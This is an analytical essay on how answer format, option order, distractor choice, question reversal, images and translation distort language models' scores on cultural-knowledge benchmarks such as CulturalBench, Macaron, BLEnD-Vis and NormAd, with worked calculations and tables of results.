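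Strict scoring explains only part of DeepSeek-V3's fall. Its Easy score implies at most about 59% on the Hard version, but it got 38.9%. Guessing could explain the rest, but DeepSeek-R1's result suggests another cause. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason before answering, which is unlikely to have taught it many facts about daily life. Yet the two models are less than 3 points apart on the Easy version and 18 points apart on the Hard one. Chiu and colleagues also let the reasoning models write at length but limited most others, presumably including V3, to a word or so. V3 may have been too ready to answer "true", or too ready to answer "false".

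The formulas fail for Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 47% on the Hard version although its Easy score implies a maximum of about 40%. Something other than missing knowledge, perhaps trouble answering in single letters, probably lowered its Easy score. Sonnet scored 17 points below V3 on Easy and 8 points above it on Hard, so even the ranking of models depends on the format.

Joint scoring also magnifies small improvements. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's Hard score by 6 points by training it on artificial cultural data. If errors are independent, going from 50% to 56%, for example, takes only 2.4 more correct judgements per hundred. The training data included judgement tasks, so practice with the format may also have contributed to the gain.

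### Separating guessing from strict scoring

The best way to separate the two causes is to turn the true/false judgements back into a choice. For each item, a researcher would record the probability the model assigns to "true" for each of the four statements, and count the item as right if the correct option has the highest probability. If o1 scored close to 90%, it could rank the options correctly without being given them together, and strict scoring would explain the fall. If it scored much lower, its Easy result depended on the options being presented together, as it would if the model worked by elimination.

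Even then, the ranking could still come from country association. To test for that, the researcher could look at which wrong options the model called true. If the model relies on country association, these should mostly be options with strong links to the country.

Chiu and colleagues already calculated such probabilities for GPT-4o. It was more than 90% sure of its answer on about 92% of the statements, and they concluded that using probabilities would probably not change their findings. But a ranking needs only the order of the four numbers, not honest uncertainty. (About 65% of the answers had a probability of exactly 100%, presumably after rounding, so a researcher would need the unrounded values to break ties.)

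The same figures are some evidence against blind guessing. GPT-4o failed about 670 Hard items, so it misjudged at least 670 statements, but its confidence was 90% or lower on only about 560 statements. So it made at least 110 errors, and probably many more, with confidence above 90%. These errors look more like firm but wrong associations than guesses.

### Questions with several right answers

On the 142 CulturalBench questions with more than one right answer, the models had an average Hard score of 20.9%, compared with 49.6% on questions with only one. The gap for o1 was 45.5 points. Together with its overall score, this implies that o1 scored about 65% on single-answer questions and 20% on the others. The annotators' gap was 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models settle on one typical answer, such as chopsticks for China, and reject others that are also correct.

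Strict scoring can't explain most of the gap. With two right answers, the model has to answer "true" twice, which is slightly harder than answering "false". For a model like o1 with the best threshold, the formulas above predict a fall from 67% to 57%, nowhere near 20%. So Chiu and colleagues are probably right about at least part of the gap.

Some of it may come from the wording, though. One item asks about common ways of eating in India and lists four statements: using chopsticks, eating with a fork and knife, eating with the hands, and "eating with a spoon only". In the Easy version, each lettered option combines two or three of these, and every option includes the spoon, so a model can find the answer just by knowing that Indians often eat with their hands and rarely with chopsticks. In the Hard version, the model has to mark "eating with a spoon only" as true, and someone who knows that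 people there eat with their hands could reasonably object to the word "only".

The human comparison is also uneven, because annotators were told they could select several options, while a model on the Hard version sees one answer at a time. Given "spoon" and a question about what Chinese people usually use, a model may interpret "true" as "the best answer". Comparing how often models reject a correct option with how often they accept a wrong one would show whether they settle on a single answer, but the all-four score combines the two kinds of error.

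### Matched true/false pairs in Macaron

A newer benchmark, *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), makes the effect of joint scoring easier to see. Native speakers from 20 countries filled in 100 templates, in English and in a local language. *Macaron* turns each multiple-choice item into one true statement, using the correct option, and one false statement, using a distractor. It tests 21 models, most of them from 2025.

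On the English items, models score much lower on true/false than on multiple choice once the scores are corrected for guessing. The raw scores are close. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) averaged 60.4% on multiple choice and 60.1% on true/false, and companies' closed reasoning models averaged 82.4% and 80.2%. But random guessing gets half of the true/false statements right. After the usual correction, the open-weight models fall to 47% on multiple choice and 20% on true/false, and the closed reasoning models to 77% and 60%.

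Elsetohy and colleagues also counted how often a model judged both statements of a pair correctly. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, which are averages over English and the local languages.

| Models | Single statements right | Both right | Both right if errors were independent | Same answer to both statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, reasoning | 78.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 33% |
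| Closed, standard | 71.7% | 48.4% | 51% | 47% |
| Open-weight | 56.6% | 18.2% | 32% | 77% |

One statement in each pair is true and the other false, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. Open-weight models did this for 77% of the pairs. They mostly answered "true" to every statement about a given scenario or "false" to every one, which scores 50% on single statements regardless of the model's knowledge.

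Elsetohy and colleagues interpret the lower paired scores as evidence that shallow habits of this kind inflate the single-statement scores. This explanation fits the open-weight models well. For the closed reasoning models, the paired score is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so their drop from 78% to 62% isn't evidence of a shortcut. o1's drop on CulturalBench looks similar.

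The effect of format also differs between models. Extended reasoning lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the English multiple-choice items from 80.2% to 70.1%, but raised its true/false score from 71.9% to 74.6%. Whether reasoning appears to help this model therefore depends on the format tested.

### The order of the options

A simpler perturbation is to shuffle the options. Someone who knows that West Javanese children snack on jelly should choose it whether it is labelled A or D. If a model's answer changes, the model may be biased toward certain positions or letters, or it may assign similar probabilities to several options.

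There is little evidence from cultural tests. One team in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, the competition based on an extended BLEnD, noticed that the order of options affected its system's answers, but the organisers' report doesn't give the size of the effect. The team's system, which reasoned step by step in the role of a local resident, scored 84% on questions about Morocco and 99.5% on those about Bulgaria. For the Bulgarian questions, at least, position can't have mattered much in the order the team used, because the system answered nearly all of them correctly.

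The organisers connect the finding with the use of the same English question for many regions with different options. But changing the options tests whether a model adapts its answer to the region, while reordering the same options tests whether it has a stable preference. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (2026) found order effects across 14 multimodal models on a set of tests that includes CVQA, an image-based cultural benchmark.

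To measure how option position affects BLEnD scores, a researcher could show a model each item four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. A model that always answers "A" would be right a quarter of the time but would never get all four versions of an item right. This test needs new runs because BLEnD lists options alphabetically, which gives each item only one arrangement. It would not detect whether a model chooses an option because of its association with a country, since moving the option does not change that association.

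### Why order matters more in surveys of values

Much more work on option order comes from studies that give models opinion surveys. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion and family, and Hofstede's dimensions, which rate national cultures on traits such as individualism. Reordering the choices was enough to make the models' answers inconsistent.

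Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's agreement with a culture is stable when the survey design changes, such as when a rating scale is reversed. They also tested whether agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found current survey methods unreliable and warned that a narrow choice of experiments can mislead.

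*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved Phi-3-mini's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi-3-mini is a small model, and larger models may be less affected. Models don't seem to have learned this effect from people, at least for personality tests. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that ChatGPT's personality scores changed with the direction of the scale, and it cites studies in which people's scores did not.

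None of these numbers applies to a test of facts, because a values survey has no answer key. If a model rates the importance of religion at 0.4 with the scale in one direction and 0.6 with it reversed, there is no way to tell from the survey which answer is "right", and the difference may be enough to make the model's answers resemble Sweden's in one run and Poland's in the next. In a test of facts, a preference for the letter A makes the model wrong whenever the right option is elsewhere. This lowers the score and adds noise but does not create an apparent opinion.

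A model can also have stable knowledge without a stable opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter by averaging a model's responses over every possible order of the options. According to a later review in *GYROval* (2026), responses were close to random after this kind of adjustment. An average of 90% on a fact test can't come from random answering, which would score about 25%.

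Removing the answer options may affect the two kinds of test differently. On a test of facts, options usually help, because the right answer is among them. But Kabir and colleagues found that models agreed with the surveyed cultures more closely when they did not have to choose from a list. This is still in dispute. *GYROval* also cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which models answered fairly consistently with and without options.

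### Where the wrong answers come from

Changing the distractors can affect a score more than reordering them, and the choice of distractors determines which shortcuts work. In the earlier sum, a distractor from a distant country usually differs from the right answer in d, an option's association with the country in the question. A distractor from a neighbouring country differs less in d, and one from the same country may not differ at all, in which case the model has to rely on the rest of the question.

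A distractor's country of origin is only a rough guide, however, to whether a model can rule it out by association. The instructions for CulturalBench's contributors include a question about when young people in Germany start drinking, with 14 as the right answer and 16, 18 and 21 as distractors. The legal drinking age in the United States is 21, but the number isn't recognizably American, so it works well as a distractor. Another item asks how South Africans like to relax all year round and offers a braai, a backyard barbecue, a beach bonfire and camping. A braai is a barbecue, so the first two options mean nearly the same thing, but only "braai" is a South African word, and a model can choose it by country association alone.

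Many of CulturalBench's distractors are foreign because the instructions told contributors to expect three wrong answers that would suit another culture, "such as US mainstream culture". For Macaron, Elsetohy and colleagues instead told contributors to write distractors from within the same culture, so that nobody could rule out an answer for looking foreign.

Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, took distractors from neighbouring countries. Their benchmark, ArabPref, covers proper behaviour in the 22 countries of the Arab League. Each question starts with one distractor that is the opposite of the right behaviour in the same country, and two that come from other Arab countries. Norms can differ sharply between neighbours. On alcohol, for example, the advice is strict avoidance in Saudi Arabia, licensed venues in Jordan,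 and few restrictions in Lebanon, so knowing only that a country is Arab isn't enough to tell these answers apart.

Liang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the options to make them more distracting. It had to remove country names, loaded words such as "progressive", and comments such as "regarded as disrespectful", so that each option described only what people do. This removes some obvious clues, but three other steps may work against it:

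- The instructions kept the right answer's wording unchanged unless a change was necessary, while the model could rewrite the distractors freely. A difference in style could then give away the answer.
- One distractor is the opposite of the right answer. A test-taker who notices two contradictory options can ignore the other two and guess with a 50% chance.
- An automatic filter replaced options that were too similar in meaning, which probably removed some of the best near misses.

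Native speakers checked the result, and some questions lost an option because more than one answer could be correct, which is a risk with close distractors. Removing an option raises the chance rate for those questions from 25% to 33%.

The best scores across benchmarks are roughly in the order one would expect, with the lowest on ArabPref.

| Benchmark | Source of the wrong options | Best score |
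|---|---|---|
| *SemEval-2026 Task 7* | Other countries or regions | 94.8% (a system using GPT-5-mini) |
| CulturalBench Easy | Often other cultures, such as the US | 89.6% (o1) |
| Macaron, English | The same culture | 89.5% (Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning) |
| ArabPref, English | The opposite behaviour, and other Arab countries | 80.5% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |

This is weak evidence that closer distractors are harder. The questions, models and dates all differ, and models score about the same on Macaron and CulturalBench despite the benchmarks' opposite instructions. ArabPref may also be harder because etiquette is less clear-cut than food. Liang and colleagues did not test models on the options before the rewriting, so we cannot tell how much the rewriting contributed to the difficulty.

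A pilot study for CulturalBench comes closest to measuring the effect of changing the options. Contributors tested their revisions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by the tenth revision its accuracy had fallen from 48.9% to 37.5%. Part of this drop could be selection, since contributors were looking for versions that this model got wrong. But accuracy also fell from 60.9% to 50.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used in the revisions. Revision therefore does lower scores by a fair amount, though the drop may not come from the options alone, because contributors could also change the questions. Some revised questions may also have become confusing, which would lower people's scores too.

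A clean test would keep the question and the right answer fixed and change only the distractors. BLEnD's published items make this possible because each template comes with every possible set of three distractors. For a question about South Korea, a researcher could compare items that include a North Korean answer with items whose distractors all come from more distant countries. If models rely partly on country association, they should do worse on the items with the North Korean answer.

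## Rewording, reversing and translating the question

Researchers can also leave the options alone and change the question. Someone who knows that small children in West Java snack on jelly should still know it when the question is reworded, starts from the jelly instead of the region, or is translated into Indonesian. If a model's answer changes, its earlier right answer may have come from a shortcut, but the model may also have learned the fact and failed to retrieve it, or the new question may require a different fact.

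In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could retrieve it. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so a question can ask for the club or, in reverse, for the band. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the missing name and asked it to fill in the rest. They then asked about the fact in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, though, the models failed to answer every version of the question for about 26% to 34% of them.

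Rewording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. In free answers, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly but only 74% when the question was reversed, a weakness known as the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, the 13 models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and nine did better on the reversed ones. A drop in accuracy on reversed multiple-choice questions therefore probably has a cause other than the reversal curse.

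Models' answers to cultural questions may be more sensitive to wording than their answers about Wikipedia facts. *MCEval* (2025) found that the effect of rephrasing depends on both the culture and the language. Answers about Dutch and Polish culture were more stable when the questions were in English, while answers about Chinese and French culture were more stable when the questions were in the native language.

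### Reversing BLEnD's questions

Tan, Zheng and colleagues built *BLEnD-Vis*, the main test of reversal on cultural items. They call the reversed questions "rephrased", but the change goes well beyond wording. They started with BLEnD's 500 templates and had GPT-4o keep those whose answers a picture could show, which excluded answers such as ages and clock times. They then dropped seven more that lacked distinct options, leaving 313. GPT-4o reversed each question, three annotators checked the results, and the team rewrote 39 by hand.

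| Format | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is a common snack for preschool kids in West Java? | toast, candy, mashed potato rice, jelly |
| Reversed | For which country/region is jelly a common snack for preschool kids? | Greece, North Korea, Assam, West Java |
| Picture | The reversed question, with "this snack" and a photo in place of "jelly" | the same four regions |

Each format has 21,782 items, matched one to one. Tan and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models (models that read both text and images) from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results:

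| Model | Original | Reversed | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.56% | 63.36% | 92.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.90% | 57.32% | 86.03% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.05% | 49.06% | 84.91% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 44.89% | 50.85% | 67.65% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.40% | 46.05% | 63.22% |
| NVILA-2B | 40.10% | 43.58% | 42.78% |
| Mean of all 12 | 53.97% | 52.03% | 69.82% |

Reversal lowered the mean by only two points. Tan and colleagues take the fall as a sign that many models match superficial patterns. But the mean combines nine models that got worse with three that got better, and those three had the lowest scores on the original questions. It also hides much larger changes between regions:

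| Region | Original | Reversed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 64.92% | 77.42% | +12.5 |
| South Korea | 58.56% | 66.99% | +8.4 |
| China | 61.87% | 67.76% | +5.9 |
| West Java | 44.16% | 44.29% | +0.1 |
| Azerbaijan | 54.13% | 43.47% | −10.7 |
| North Korea | 49.46% | 35.48% | −14.0 |
| Algeria | 50.74% | 36.75% | −14.0 |

The gap between the best and worst region grew from 22 points to 42. The earlier sum, a + b + d + k, helps to explain this. In the original question, four options compete for one country. In the reversed question, four countries compete for one thing, so its general appeal (a) and its fit with the question (b) are the same for every choice and cancel out. Association (d) and specific knowledge (k) remain, and the preference for a country c is then

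s(c) = e(c) + d(c, o) + k(q, c, o)

where e is the general appeal of the country's name, which made no difference before because the country never changed. A model that cannot place jelly may default to a well-known country. This default gives it free points on American items and costs it points on North Korean ones.

The regional pattern fits such a default, but it could also arise without one. It may be easier to infer the United States from baseball than the reverse. Counting how often models pick the US when it is a wrong option would separate the two explanations. The few published examples are mixed. When asked where skiing is the most popular winter sport, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the US (the answer key said the UK). But when asked where chess is the most popular sport without a ball, it chose North Korea over Greece.

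The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues report are not evidence of a default. Models gave the same wrong answer to the text and picture versions of 8.13% of North Korean items but only 2.00% of American ones, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a shared pull towards well-known countries. But the models also made far more mistakes about North Korea. Among the items they got wrong in both formats, they repeated the same wrong answer 24% of the time for North Korea and 25% for the US, both below the 33% expected from picking at random among three wrong options.

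### Association works in both directions

Reversing a question does not remove the term d. One *BLEnD-Vis* item asks for the most popular summer sport in Ethiopia and offers volleyball, running, swimming and badminton. The reversed item asks where running is the most popular summer sport and offers Spain, Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. A model that has only learned to associate Ethiopia with distance runners will get both right without knowing which summer sports are popular there.

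If anything, association matters more in the reversed question, because all the options are regions and a model can no longer eliminate one for being an unlikely snack. A high score in both directions shows that a model consistently links a thing to a place, but the link may still be a stereotype.

Success in both directions also doesn't prove that the model has one fact it can use either way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found little sign of a single representation of each fact. The models seemed to store the two directions separately, and they succeeded in reverse only if training had made them predict the fact in that direction too.

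A fall in score is just as hard to interpret, because the reversed question often needs different knowledge. A mother from Bandung can pick jelly from a list of snacks because she knows what children around her eat. To choose West Java over Greece, North Korea and Assam with confidence, she would also have to know what children eat there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that reversing a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" has a valid inverse, but "Children in West Java eat jelly" does not, because children elsewhere eat it too.

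Tan and colleagues filtered out items where a wrong region could also be a valid answer, but the filter can miss some, because a snack can be common in Greece without appearing among BLEnD's few Greek answers. Such misses are more likely for ordinary things like jelly than for regional specialities like cilok, and may explain part of the fall.

### Do the pictures give the answer away?

Ten of the 12 models did better with pictures than with the reversed text, and the mean rose by almost 18 points. The picture format ought to be harder, because the model has to recognise the snack before it can say where it comes from. Tan and colleagues suggest that images carry extra cultural cues, and warn that high picture scores can hide weak knowledge.

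The way the pictures were made gives good reason to suspect this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 from prompts containing the original question and a request for a photo of the answer "in" the named region. A picture of jelly in West Java may therefore include an Indonesian shop sign or a batik tablecloth. Annotators checked a sample of 500 and rejected 5.4%, but they were judging whether each picture showed the right thing. They rejected a landscape meant to show Qabala, in Azerbaijan, for being too generic, so the check favoured pictures that reveal the region.

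The scores by topic also suggest that models use the background of the picture. On reversed text, mean accuracy ranged from 44% for family questions to 66% for work. With pictures, it was between 67% and 71% for every topic. Family and education questions gained about 26 points each, even though their answers are often hard to photograph. Food questions gained only 17, but they should have gained the most if models mainly recognised the object.

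Tan and colleagues defend their use of generated pictures by comparing them with real photos that annotators had found online. On 100 facts, three models averaged 74.7% with the generated pictures and 76.3% with the real photos. This is fair evidence that the two kinds are about equally easy, but models could be using the background to guess the region in both.

Other experiments confirm that models use such clues. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, pasted a small foreign flag into the corner of pictures of dishes, clothes and instruments, and accuracy fell by up to 18.4%. A foreign landmark lowered it by up to 6.9%. *World in a Frame* (2025) found that when models assigned a food to a country, the background influenced them more than the other foods in the picture did.

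Pictures no longer help when a model has to name the item itself. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models identify cultural concepts from images much less accurately than they answer text questions about them. In *BLEnD-Vis*, a model only has to name the region, which it can sometimes do without recognising the snack. A cleaner test would ask for a picture of jelly without naming a region in the instructions, or put the same bowl of jelly in a Greek kitchen and check whether the answer changes to Greece.

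Tan and colleagues also report that models got both the reversed text and the picture right on only 42.19% of items, and they describe this as fragile knowledge. But no model can get both right more often than it gets the text right. GPT-4o's joint score was 60.83%, so it was right on the picture in 96% of the cases where it was right on the text. Its low joint score comes almost entirely from the text questions. (They give the share of matching answers as 62.53%, but that figure counts any two wrong answers as a match. By their own detailed breakdown, models gave the same answer about 47% of the time.)

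### The same question in eight languages

Translation should not change the answer to a question that names a country. If the question names no country, its language is a clue to where the user lives, so a different answer may be sensible in another language.

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen tested three open models on 391 BLEnD items in eight languages, including English and Persian. The items did not name the country, and GPT-5.2 translated the options. The researchers ran the items with and without an instruction to answer as a person from a particular country.

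| Model | Agreement between two languages | Same answer in all eight | Agreement, given a nationality | All eight, given a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.2% | 9.2% | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 18.2% | 57.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.6% | 35.5% | 71.4% | 38.7% |

When the prompt gives no nationality, disagreement between languages is not necessarily a failure. The last two columns are more damaging because agreement rose by only one to three points when the prompt specified a country, even though the language should then no longer matter.

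Resck and colleagues argue that models lean towards the country associated with the question's language, so that a question in Greek gets more answers associated with Greece. The lean they find is small. As an answer forms inside the model, the question's language raises the share for the associated country by only about two to four percentage points more than other languages do. That can't explain why a model's answers in two languages differ on a third to a half of the items. Most of these differences probably come from weaker comprehension, or from preferences so slight that any change would reverse them. The smallest model's answers differed most between languages, yet it had the weakest lean, which fits this reading. Some of the differences may also come from the translations, since a check of 240 samples found problems with the answer options in 7%.

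Consistency across languages is also a poor measure of cultural knowledge. Resck and colleagues trained the models to give the same answer in every language. Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy on ordinary BLEnD questions about the eight countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question also changes the cultural context models assume in open-ended replies, and that replies are worse in languages with little training data. Both effects contribute to the gap that *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* defines between a model's results on English questions that name the country and its results on translated questions that don't. A large gap may mean that the model failed to infer the country, or just that it is weak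 in the language.

### Separating language skill from access to knowledge

A model may have learned more about Greek customs from Greek text and still score lower in Greek because it understands English better. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the effects of cultural knowledge and language skill separately by giving 79 models two kinds of multiple-choice question in English and 13 other languages.

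The culture-agnostic questions, which need no local knowledge, come from Global-MMLU, a general knowledge test in many languages. The culture-specific questions come mostly from local exams and similar sources, and the team had Claude Sonnet 4 translate them into English. Native speakers confirmed that these questions need local knowledge, and the team kept only good translations.

Since one set may simply be harder, raw scores on the two are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. In its simplest form,

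P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Each model gets a separate θ for each kind of question in each language, while a question keeps the same b in every language. Three subtractions follow:

- GlobalGap = θ(agnostic, local language) − θ(agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(specific, local language) − θ(specific, English)
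- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse the model performs in the local language. LocalGap combines the same drop in performance with any benefit of asking about a culture in its own language, so the difference between them should be only that benefit.

| Languages, from least to most training text | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
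| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The units are log-odds. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the gaps in the first row lower that chance to 41% in Telugu or Nepali when the question is culture-agnostic, but only to 64% when it is culture-specific.

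GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was negative for every model and language in the main comparison. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. It was also larger for models from the region, with Chinese models averaging 1.44 in Chinese and other models 0.74. Even before the correction, the four closed models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on culture-specific questions in the local language in most cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have the local knowledge but can't show it because their language skills are weak.

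### What else could produce the KnowledgeGap

The two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions, the culture-agnostic ones from English into the local language and the culture-specific ones from the local language into English. If even a good translation lowers a model's score on a question by t, it lowers GlobalGap by t and raises LocalGap by t, which adds 2t to KnowledgeGap without any cultural knowledge. Memorization would raise KnowledgeGap in the same way, because a model is more likely to have seen a question in its original language. Either effect would appear in nearly every language, as the KnowledgeGap does.

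Guessing may also inflate the KnowledgeGap. The formula allows the chance of a right answer to fall to zero, but with four options it cannot fall much below 25%. Suppose that a model knows 80% of the culture-agnostic answers and 30% of the culture-specific ones in English, and guesses the rest. In another language, its log-odds of knowing an answer fall by 1 for both kinds of question. Its measured gaps would be about −0.9 on the agnostic questions and −0.5 on the specific ones, giving a KnowledgeGap of 0.4 when the true value is zero. Guessing has this effect only if the culture-specific questions are harder, and it can't make a LocalGap positive on its own. The closed models' results are therefore stronger evidence than the 98%, though translation and memorization could still have helped those models.

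A good control would be to write culture-specific questions in English first and then translate them into the local language. If the KnowledgeGap remained, neither translation nor memory of the original wording could be its main cause. The gap would still include country association, which may well be stronger in the local language too.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) gives reason for caution about the optimistic reading. It uses questions from Igbo sources in Nigeria, verified by native speakers. Most models lacked the knowledge even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse without significantly changing how much they knew. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on cultural knowledge in Igbo. These results are compatible with a positive KnowledgeGap, since language skill fell while knowledge scores stayed about the same. But KnowledgeGap compares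 two languages and does not measure the level of knowledge in either, so a model can have a large one and still know very little about Igbo life.

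## Items that need more than one judgement

A model can often answer an ordinary item with a single association, so some researchers write items that need several linked judgements. If a shortcut works 40% of the time on each of two independent steps, it gets both right only 16% of the time. But ordinary errors also compound across steps, as on CulturalBench's Hard version, so a low score may not mean that the item blocked a shortcut. Researchers have to score each step separately to find out what went wrong. Separate scoring is also useful for older benchmarks, because some of their apparently simple questions already combine two judgements.

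### Two decisions behind one answer

NormAd, a benchmark of short stories about manners in 75 countries, has questions that need more than one judgement. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) audits what NormAd's scores measure. The model is asked whether the behaviour in a story is acceptable and answers "yes", "no" or "neither". It sees each of the 2,615 stories at three levels of context: with a specific rule, with a country and an abstract value, and with a country alone.

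The answer depends on whether the norm applies to the action (applicability) and, if it does, whether the action follows it (conformity). NormAd pairs 797 stories with a rule from a different cultural region that has nothing to do with the story, so the right answer is "neither". In one, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about dressing neatly. The prompt doesn't explain what "neither" means.

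Singh and colleagues gave seven models the original question, and then a separate question for each decision. They scored the separate questions with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant rules that the model calls irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant rules that it calls relevant. J is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing or giving the same answer every time.

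| Context shown | Accuracy on the original question | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 78.4% | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Country and value | 61.2% | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 54.6% | 0.045 | 0.534 |

With only a country shown, applicability is near chance, while conformity is still well above it. The single accuracy figure hides this difference.

### The fault in the country-only version

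Part of this drop comes from the test's design. "Neither" is correct because a particular rule doesn't apply, but the country-only version leaves that rule out. For Maria's story, the model is given only the story and the word "Peru", although the story was written for Austria. An expert on Peru would reasonably answer that Peruvian norms do bear on greeting and thanking a host, and that answer would be marked wrong. An expert who answered every story this way would get a J of exactly 0, so the models' J of 0.045 is not evidence that they have little knowledge of Peru.

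The flaw also distorts overall accuracy. Only 69.5% of the stories have "yes" or "no" as the right answer, which sets a practical ceiling on scores for the country-only version. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 94% of those stories right, but its overall score looks mediocre at 65.3% because it got none of the "neither" stories right.

The fall in conformity counts against the models even though they weren't given the rule. Singh and colleagues measured conformity only on stories where the rule applies, and the models are supposed to know that rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 3% of violations when it was given the rule and 40% when it was given only the country. It could evidently apply the rules, so it either didn't know many of them or was reluctant to condemn behaviour without being given one. The two leading models also differ a lot. Of 22 stories about gift-giving mistakes in Latin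 America, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the behaviour in 19 and Gemini in one.

The runs without a country showed that general good manners are enough to judge many of the stories correctly, so even the conformity score does not measure local knowledge alone. NormAd also has no human scores for the country-only version.

Singh and colleagues tried to fix the original question by defining "neither". The definition raised the share of "neither" stories that models got right by 33 percentage points when they saw the rule, but by only 12 when they saw just the country. Some of the larger gain came from permission to use the option, because a vague clause that defined nothing also raised the share, from 47% to 66%. With a four-option question that spelled out both decisions, models identified 69% of the "neither" stories in the country-only version, but they also called the norms irrelevant in 59% of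 the other stories. None of these single questions could replace the two separate ones.

### Small models confuse the two decisions

Separate questions only work if a model can make each decision separately. A rule about punctuality is equally relevant to a guest who arrives on time and one who arrives late, so a model should call it irrelevant equally often in both cases. When given the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had rates that differed by no more than one percentage point between the two cases. The five small open models, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters, called the rule irrelevant 38 percentage points more often when the character had broken it. They apparently confuse "this behaviour is wrong" with "this rule doesn't apply".

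The gap varies too much among small models for size to be the whole explanation, though Singh and colleagues suggest that small models may be limited in what they can represent. The gap is 55 to 60 points for Mistral 7B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3B, but only 6 and 11 points for Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models, one of which has 4 billion parameters. Training may matter as much as size. Asking Gemma to write a short rationale before answering cut its gap from 56 points to 15, so much of the confusion seems avoidable.

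### Finding the province first

In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined two steps in each question. Their test, ID-MoCQA, adapts questions from IndoCulture, a benchmark on 11 Indonesian provinces. In one original question, Mrs Gabe, in North Sumatra, wants to buy fabric for her daughter-in-law, and the options are three kinds of cloth, *kain koffo*, *kain ulos* and *kain lantung*. Permadi and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, replace the province's name with a clue, "the region where Tor-tor dance is performed during important ceremonies". The model taking the test has to work out the province and then choose the cloth. Other clues use historical figures, landmarks, dates or comparisons between provinces. The final test has 7,795 questions in Indonesian and the same number in English, all based on 1,847 originals.

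Three Indonesian graduates answered the questions without looking anything up. They named the right province 95.1% of the time but got both steps right only 70.0% of the time. The best models did better (these scores are for the Indonesian version):

| Test-taker | Both steps right |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5% |
| Indonesian graduates | 70.0% |
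| SeaLLM 7B | 51.0% |

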